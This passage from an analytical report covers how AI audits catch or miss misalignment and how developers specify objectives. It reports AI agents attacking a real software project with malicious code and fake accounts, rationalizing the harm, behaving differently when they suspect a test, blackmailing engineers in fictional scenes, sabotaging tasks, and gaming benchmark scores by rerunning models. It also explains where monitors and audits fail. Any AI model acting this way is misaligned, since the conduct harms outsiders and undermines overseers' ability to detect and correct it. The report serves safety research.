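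Suppose an audit still catches 58 per cent of flawed models but also flags half of the sound ones. Of the original 1,000 models, 492 now pass, and 42 of those (8.5 per cent) have a flaw. Of the 508 flagged, 58 (11.4 per cent) have a flaw. Both figures are close to the 10 per cent the developers started with, so they have learned almost nothing from the audit.

A longer audit should do better than one based on a few answers, because auditors can follow up their suspicions. Bowman found worrying behaviour in the benign models but couldn't substantiate it, whereas a record of a model disabling a safety monitor is hard to explain innocently. AuditBench can't measure false alarms about benign models, because all its models have a planted behaviour and the agent has to submit ten guesses whatever it finds.

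### What 2,100 clean conversations would prove

The calculations so far concern whether a model has a flaw at all, but developers may also want to know how often a flaw could appear in use. Suppose Petri produced 2,100 conversations with a model and none contained sabotage. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that the model commits sabotage in at most 0.14 per cent of conversations, which would still allow about 1,400 cases in a million.

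Petri's conversations don't support even this much, because the rule requires a random sample of real use and Petri's instructions deliberately create situations in which a model might misbehave. Treutlein and colleagues warn that its scores are meaningful only for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on an arbitrary, adversarial mix of prompts. The saboteurs mostly attacked Anthropic's own work, so an audit without realistic examples of that work could have found no sabotage, however often it happened in practice.

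The conversations aren't independent either, since about three came from each instruction. If all three always turned out the same way, there would be only 700 separate trials and the bound would rise to 0.43 per cent. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure, but Petri's overall reports left out two of the three saboteurs. And a model might behave well only because it had recognised the audit.

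Choosing difficult situations on purpose can reveal sabotage that is rare in ordinary use. Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in less than 1 per cent of ordinary users' coding sessions, but Petri produced clear examples from both. For the situations its instructions cover, a clean result from Petri may therefore be stronger evidence than a clean result from 2,100 conversations picked at random. It is little evidence about situations nobody thought to include, and it can't be converted into a failure rate. To estimate that rate, auditors would have to sample real use, where rare sabotage is easy to miss. If a model committed sabotage in 1 conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 2,100 would contain no examples 81 per cent of the time.

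## What audits of released models have caught and missed

When a company audits a new model before release, nobody has a list of its flaws, and a flaw the audit misses may be discovered only when it causes an incident. Several models caused incidents in 2026, and their developers and testers published enough to compare the audits with what happened.

### From internal review to release

Developers describe their checks of a model in a published document called a system card. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous to release to the public, is 244 pages long. Anthropic added a new step for this model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) before staff could use it widely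 as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself.

Anthropic also reported what earlier versions of the model did during training and internal use, and nearly all the severe incidents involved those versions. In one training episode, the model considered how to hide its actions from the program grading it. It wrote none of this in its scratchpad, where it normally sets out its reasoning, so anyone who read only the scratchpad would have missed it.

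Anthropic's audits also pair Petri with a human investigator, the combination that caught all three planted saboteurs. Based on that result, Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. Some developers also give outside testers early access. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

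Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" to date but also wrote that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains how both can be true, using the system card's comparison to mountain guides, whose skill takes climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, it is five times as risky. Auditors who measure only how often a model misbehaves can therefore report an improvement even though the risk has grown.

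### Gemini in 17 staged scenarios

Petri can push a model towards the behaviour being tested for. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Petri sometimes started the model's reply with misaligned reasoning, so they built a version that can also set up a scenario and observe the model's behaviour without steering it. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) used this version to give Gemini models simulated coding and research jobs based on 17 scenarios. In some, sabotage would protect the model or give it more power. In others, sabotage would help the model finish a legitimate task in a way the user hadn't intended.

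The Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the team's own summary, gives a rate of up to 8 per cent when the auditor tried to provoke them. The researchers attributed much of this to overeagerness. Gemini sometimes recognised a scene as fiction and played the misaligned AI that the plot seemed to call for. At other times, it pursued its task so hard that it ignored unstated limits.

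They tested this explanation by changing the scenes. In one, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sabotaged the work in 6.2 per cent of runs. When an AI investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), the rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Across the scenes, adding realism and removing nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

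That is reassuring in one respect, because if Gemini had behaved well only when it recognised the tests, more realistic tests should have produced more sabotage. However, real spreadsheets and emails can also contain provocative sentences. In a reply to readers, one of the researchers argued that a model this sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never avoid all of them.

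### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a security exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had also given the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools.

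Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

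Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) were affected. This figure does not give the model's underlying rate of misbehaviour, even for this exercise, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

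The agents had no instructions to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed any. In effect, the institute left a requirement unwritten and relied on training to supply it. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

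*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at UK AISI of whether it would have helped to tell Mythos 5 more. On long tasks, the model periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue from there in a simulator with no internet access.

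With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition was therefore far more effective than the clarifications, from which the model could have inferred the rule. The failure rate is still worrying, though the model might follow a rule more reliably if it appeared in the operator's original instructions rather than in a summary.

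The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked Mythos 5 about the attack. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it still attacked when left to continue. An auditor who only interviewed the model would not have foreseen the attack. Five other models also often attacked where they said an attack would do harm. For three of them, the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends partly on the question.

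Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that made finishing seem acceptable, but they couldn't check without access to the training data.

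### What the earlier audits had said

Anthropic had four similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and its system cards had already described milder examples of both. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. The audits had therefore found the right kinds of flaw but had not shown how serious they could become.

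Anthropic attributes this to never having tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. This gap resembles a missing requirement, which a software tester has no reason to test. Anthropic's new tests include such an exercise, but it expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic also misread the evidence at first. On July 30 it described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, but it later withdrew that interpretation. When researchers showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding events, the copies were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

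Google DeepMind's explanation for Gemini's behavior, that it plays along with fiction, resembles the one Anthropic gave up. Google DeepMind's has better support because the researchers changed the scenes and measured the effect. But the scenes were fictional, so the Gram results can't show whether Gemini would mistake a real situation for fiction, as Claude did.

### How the incidents came to light

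The unsanctioned activity at UK AISI began on July 25, and the institute discovered it on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. The exercise had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the agents.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. All four happened in tests of the models' skill that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so it had evidence of serious misbehaviour in its records for months.

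It then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Someone who read 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a 0.15 per cent chance of seeing even one of those seven runs. But four known incidents, like the three saboteurs, are too few to show that the search finds nearly everything, even though all of them were found.

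Järviniemi and colleagues cite three notices and nine reports that OpenAI had published about its own agents by mid-September 2026. The notices cover incidents including ones that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and RubyGems, a library of software packages. The reports cover other misalignment. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had departed from a test of their cybersecurity skills that spring. Outsiders also found evidence. Transluce, a research organisation, reported traces of agents' hacking attempts on a public service that scans web links, and Järviniemi and colleagues include this among the incidents involving OpenAI's models.

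Security alerts, searches of old records and outside researchers all found behaviour that audits had missed. Monitors can miss it too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

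An audit found the problem in GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders in simulated exercises more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install.) The institute found this before the public release, but by then it already knew from the July incident what to look for.

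### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, several times each, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model stopped without trying, the researchers read its reasoning to learn why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
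| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

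The two zeros have different explanations. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack and usually said that it would be wrong. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed one but mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry it out, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further.

The improvement from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models looks very large, but evaluation awareness may explain part of it. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The later models did both much more often.

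Suspecting a test could make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model is as reckless as Mythos 5 and attacks in 60 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing, but never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 95 per cent of the time, it will attack in 0.05 × 60, or 3 per cent, of runs. Auditors would see a 20-fold improvement, even though the model had become no safer in situations it took to be real. Nobody has shown that this happened. A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still decline to attack for good reasons, and newer Claude models also had more alignment training. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

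A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make the test exaggerate the danger. If the model thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack them because it believes nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Google DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini usually behaved better when it recognised a test, but sometimes concluded that the test was of its ability to deceive and tried to pass by deceiving.

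Auditors shouldn't dismiss misbehaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation. Claude expressed the same belief while attacking real systems, and OpenAI has found models expressing it in 0.76 per cent of a sample of real internal work.

Different tests of the same models can give very different results. In Anthropic's simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. UK AISI's figures were 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The tests differed in their scenarios and in what counted as harmful, so both sets of figures could be right. But anyone who had seen only UK AISI's figures would have thought much better of the newer models.

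### More realistic tests and a look inside

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini models real coding tasks from the company's safety research. Some tasks offered a chance to weaken a monitor that watches models like Gemini. The models rarely suspected they were being tested, and none schemed unless the researchers added prompts to encourage it.

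The researchers also checked that their tests could detect scheming by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, and prompts that encouraged it to act on that goal. The model then schemed and sabotaged more often in every test. This makes the clean results for ordinary Gemini more informative, although a model that acquired its own goal in training might behave more subtly than one following a prompt.

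A reader pointed out that UK AISI found much more evaluation awareness in similar tests when it showed models two transcripts and asked which was the test. Google DeepMind's team had not tried this but expected it to give higher numbers for Gemini too. They consider such numbers an upper limit, because picking out a test from two transcripts is easier than noticing one while working.

Auditors can also examine a model's internal activity. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can establish for regulators, cites an experiment in which simple detectors reading this activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Such a detector would be very useful for checking a suspicious transcript, but much less useful for searching everything a model writes. If 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones.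 The detector would flag nearly all of these along with about 10,000 honest answers, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

It isn't clear that such a detector would have helped with Mythos 5. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that its claims about a simulation were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. If a model has reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, there may be no deliberate lie to detect.

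### What outside auditors could check

After studying its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It added that the safeguards on its released models, which were absent from the exercises, would provide further protection.

That judgement is about behaviour nobody has observed, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the flaws investigators found. One transcript of Mythos 5 creating fake accounts to pressure a programmer proves that the model can do this, no matter how artificial the exercise was. To estimate how many serious flaws remain, Anthropic would need to know what share its audit catches, and detection rates for planted flaws vary too much to estimate that share for a new model.

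Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its incidents, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. UK AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR. These investigations start from known incidents, whereas an outside auditor who examined a model before release would first have to decide what to check.

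Auditors could check some precise requirements directly. Anthropic's four incidents happened because exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet weren't, and an auditor can test whether each machine has internet access. Auditors could also confirm that a company keeps complete records of its tests, that someone reviews them for misbehaviour as well as skill, and that monitoring is running before an exercise starts. These checks might have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner, and none requires a definition of good behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

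Finding a standard to audit the model itself against is harder. Several developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, and an auditor could check for violations. But the company being audited wrote the specification, and an auditor who samples the model's behaviour will face the same problems as the company's own staff, because some failures are rare and a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Position* argues that rules about a model's hidden or long-term properties should openly state the limits of current tests.

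Outside auditors may also be less independent than they seem if they use the same tools. Järviniemi and colleagues, for instance, used Claude Opus 5 both to run their simulated exercises and to classify the results, including those for Opus 5. An auditor could learn more by testing the company's audit as well as its model. She could plant flaws in several copies of the model, mix them with untouched copies, and report how many of the flaws the company's staff found and how many untouched copies they wrongly flagged.

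## Attempts to specify better what a trained model should pursue

A developer who improves the written guidelines for a chat model has to retrain the model on material based on them, then watch how it behaves. She can't prove that the model follows the new guidelines, whereas a programmer who tightens a specification can change the code and prove that it meets the new version.

### From written guidelines to behaviour

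*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read and debate. Before the text can affect a model, developers have to turn it into example conversations, instructions for judges or scores for answers. Training then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to fit those examples and scores.

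The meaning can change at each step. Suppose the guidelines forbid telling users what they want to hear, but all the training examples for this rule concern politics. The model may learn not to give in to users on tax policy but still praise a bad poem. It would then break the rule even though the rule was right and the model fitted its training. Trying to prove a program correct would expose a breach like this, but nobody can attempt such a proof about flattery.

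OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, and only the first goes away with time. Training lags behind the text, which usually describes behaviour the company expects to reach within three months. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the text, and it can't cover every situation. Finally, a model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons, as the CoinRun agent did.

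OpenAI's Model Spec has a few rules that nobody can override, such as refusing to help a user make a bomb, and many defaults that users and developers can change. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the rules about style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the changes because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

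Values leave fewer gaps than rules do, but they are harder to audit. Anyone can check whether an answer keeps to a three-paragraph limit, though the limit will be wrong whenever a user needs four. "Care" covers both cases, but two auditors could disagree about whether an answer shows it. Some of the new defaults are still quite easy to check. For example, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because the user seems likely to prefer it. An auditor could ask the same question with and without a hint about the user's politics, and compare the answers.

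Examples can make a vague value more precise, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. People who understand a value quite differently will agree on an obvious case, so neither they nor a model can learn from it which understanding OpenAI intends.

### Training a model on reasons

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution that sets out how Claude should act and why. The best evidence on whether such a text can change behaviour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who were trying to fix a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. When acting as an agent in fictional scenes, the model sometimes did something seriously wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down.

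Kutasov and colleagues think the model misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In their view, when the model had to act as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. One sign of this is that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

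| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenes like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenes, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly weak, since every example showed the model resisting a temptation very like the ones in the test. To get the better answers in the third row, the researchers added instructions that encouraged the model to be open, respect rules and admit uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training on the answers. Azarbal and colleagues had used the same method with a prompt that urged a model to pass faulty tests, and their model learned to cheat more even though the answers it was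 trained on were honest. In both experiments, the model seems to have learned from the reasons expressed in the answers as well as from the behavior they showed.

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training is quite unlike the test. The researchers generated these conversations from sections of the constitution and had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant section more closely. Without that rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The written specification therefore had a large effect, but only after Claude had used it to produce good examples.

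Training on scenes like the test lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in an older version of Anthropic's alignment audit. Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenes like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

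Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. This combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. But models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

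The results don't show that training on reasons solves the general problem. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and they acknowledge that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations. Anthropic used the methods in every model it released from Opus 4.5 to May 2026, and presumably in Mythos 5, which still attacked a stranger's software project in July.

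### Can people say what they want?

Better training can't help if the objective is wrong. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without expertise in AI could state simple objectives. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they had to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a reward (points for taking certain actions when certain facts are true).

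Only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was including a condition that was true only partway through the task. For instance, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. Rewarding an intermediate step did less harm in these short tasks, but it kept Van Roy's agent from ever reaching its goal.

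In a follow-up with five people, the videos showed when each fact stopped being true. The number of correct goals rose to 11 of 15, and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. The group was tiny, but the size of the change suggests that people specify objectives better when they can see how the facts change as the robot acts. A second follow-up, with a simpler kind of reward, found no difference between goals and rewards.

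People were much better at reading objectives than at writing them. Another 15 participants read a correct goal or reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards. Guessing alone would give 33 per cent, so allowing for correct guesses, they understood about 90 per cent of the goals. This fits Krentsel and colleagues' point that people judge a concrete case more readily than they state a rule. It also suggests that an AI system could draft an objective and show people what would follow from it.

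That would be harder for a chat model. These tasks had six or seven facts and no randomness, so a participant could consider everything that mattered. The participants also only had to describe behaviour they had just seen, whereas a developer has to decide what she wants in situations she has never imagined.

### The case for a mathematical guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make an ambitious case for formal specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

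Such a system could give stronger assurance than testing, because a proof covers every situation that the world model describes. A clean test record can't establish that failures are very rare, and a model may recognise the tests. If the verifier checks each plan before anyone carries it out, people don't have to understand or trust the model that produced the plan. They can also keep the same world model and specification when they retrain the AI. The specification only has to exclude outcomes bad enough to justify the effort, without defining a good answer, and AI is making the proofs much easier to produce.

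But a proof requires a mathematical description of both the world and the harm. Suppose a laboratory lets an agent order DNA and wants a guarantee that no order will make anyone ill. The world model would have to predict what any sequence could do in a human body, which biologists can't do. The laboratory could instead prove that no order matches a list of known dangerous sequences, but the agent could still order a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Harm that works through people is even harder to describe mathematically. When Mythos 5 created fake accounts to put pressure on a programmer, every message was ordinary text, and no formula separates manipulative messages from persuasive ones.

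Supporters can answer that the verifier should reject any plan it can't show to be safe. That works for an agent with a narrow job, but the verifier would reject nearly all the plans of an agent that writes to strangers or does research. The guarantee also depends on the world model being accurate. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model omits something important, the real chance of harm could be as high as about 1 per cent.

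ARIA, a British research agency, has funded work on tools for this approach through Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme. The large proofs AI agents have produced so far, such as those for 123 software libraries, concern ordinary programs, not an AI system's effects on the world. They still matter for AI safety because some useful restrictions on a model are restrictions on ordinary programs. For example, "No traffic leaves the test network" is easy to state formally, and enforcing it would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. A broader rule such as "Do not harm strangers" would have covered many more situations, but nobody can state it formally.

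### Is reward hacking a fault in the specification?

Training reinforces whatever scores well, though developers often describe reward hacking as cheating by the model. The agent whose key-value store stored nothing had found an excellent solution to the problem as the benchmark defined it. On this view, the optimiser worked properly and the objective was wrong, so "misspecification" is a better name for reward hacking.

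A developer can add a reward model or a monitor to catch bad solutions, but the model then trains against the combined score and can exploit any mistake in the new part. More capable models search more widely and find mistakes that weaker models would have missed. The developer also has less information than the model, which can try millions of solutions and learn from the score of each, while people can judge only a small number of them. Repairing exploits one at a time may therefore work for a while and eventually fail.

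A specification can't exclude every exploit if nobody can foresee them all, so this is a weaker argument for better specification than it seems. What developers should do depends on whether they lack the necessary knowledge or have it and fail to use it.

In many cases, developers already know enough to specify the objective better. Everyone who ran the UK AI Security Institute's exercise knew that an agent shouldn't attack a stranger's project, and Mythos 5 usually reached the same conclusion once it had a few facts about the maintainer. If the researchers are right that training had rewarded finished tasks too heavily, the developers could have used that knowledge in the training score, for example by having a judge assess what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded.

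Developers could also let an agent report that a task is impossible. In Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 usually did something severely harmful. An agent that can earn credit by showing that a file is missing has less reason to break into another system to look for it. But it might then call every difficult task impossible. To discourage this, developers could require it to state the probability, p, that a reviewer will uphold its report, and deduct (p − outcome)² from its reward, where the outcome is 1 if the reviewer upholds the report and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is 30 per cent, stating 0.3 loses the agent 0.21 on average and stating 0.9 loses it 0.57, so it does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

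Other exploits depend on something nobody has thought of. Developers can learn about these only by inspecting what the model does, including in some randomly chosen runs where nothing seems wrong. This is a reason to use both approaches, auditing the model to discover what the specification lacks and then adding it to the reward used in training.

Correcting the reward does not prevent every unwanted behaviour. It would not have helped with the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, or with Azarbal and colleagues' model, which learned to cheat from data with no cheating in it.

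### Repairing faults that developers can measure

Once auditors have found a fault and written a test for it, AI agents can do much of the repair. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included flattery, deception, leaking private information and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared the results.

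The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new model had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the benchmarks. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

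For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on larger models, and mostly reduced the fault in conversations with Petri. When the researchers gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of test can improve the score without fixing the behaviour.

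The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Picking the best of many attempts also exaggerates the improvement. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than average. The agents exploited this, and 26 of the 39 methods flagged as cheating reran the same model to get a luckier score.

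The repairs lowered scores for following precise instructions in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder task of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65 per cent in a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive because Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. But it had been working to raise that same Petri score, so a fresh audit might show a larger gap.

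If agents that cost a few dollars an hour each can repair a known fault in two days, finding faults and writing good tests for them becomes more valuable. The agents can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed, because they have no score to raise. They would also be slower to repair faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days, since each attempt would need many long runs.

### Revising the objective without training to the test

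Small projects use the same loop of audit and repair. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while the model's accuracy fell. He advises examining the parts of the reward separately in such cases and auditing the model's behaviour. One of his remedies is to count the other parts of the reward only when the answer is correct. For example, a search agent might earn 1 point for a correct answer and up to half a point for each of four good habits, such as using its tools sensibly. A wrong answer with full marks for habits would earn 2 points, twice as much as a correct answer with none. With the remedy, the wrong answer would earn nothing.

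Finding out what needs fixing takes more work with a large model. Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's current standard process, in which researchers suggest a cause for a fault, test it by experiment, look for a remedy that also works on tests outside the training, and then apply it in a full training run while watching for side effects. OpenAI revises the Model Spec in response to public complaints, new products and ambiguities found in testing. It has also published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's statements as possible, to show where its models depart from the text or interpret it differently than intended.

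When a model's behaviour doesn't match its specification, either could be wrong. OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and may change the model or the text. Changing the text is right if the model's behaviour is what people wanted. But it is also easier than changing the model, and a company that did it too often would end up with a specification that only described what its models already did, and every audit would find that they complied.

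Retraining the model carries a different risk, because it can remove the evidence of a fault and leave the fault in place. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 have a serious flaw, and the audit catches 58 of them with no false alarms. If developers retrain those 58 until they pass, all 1,000 models will have passed, including the 42 flawed models the audit missed and any of the 58 whose flaw survived retraining.

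| Share of caught models that retraining really repairs | Flawed models among the 1,000 that finally pass |
|---|---|
| All | 42 (4.2%) |
| Half | 71 (7.1%) |
| None | 100 (10%) |

In the last row, the audit's only effect is to make all 1,000 models look safe. The developers may even be worse off, because they can no longer distinguish the 58 models they had identified from the rest. Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases like the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

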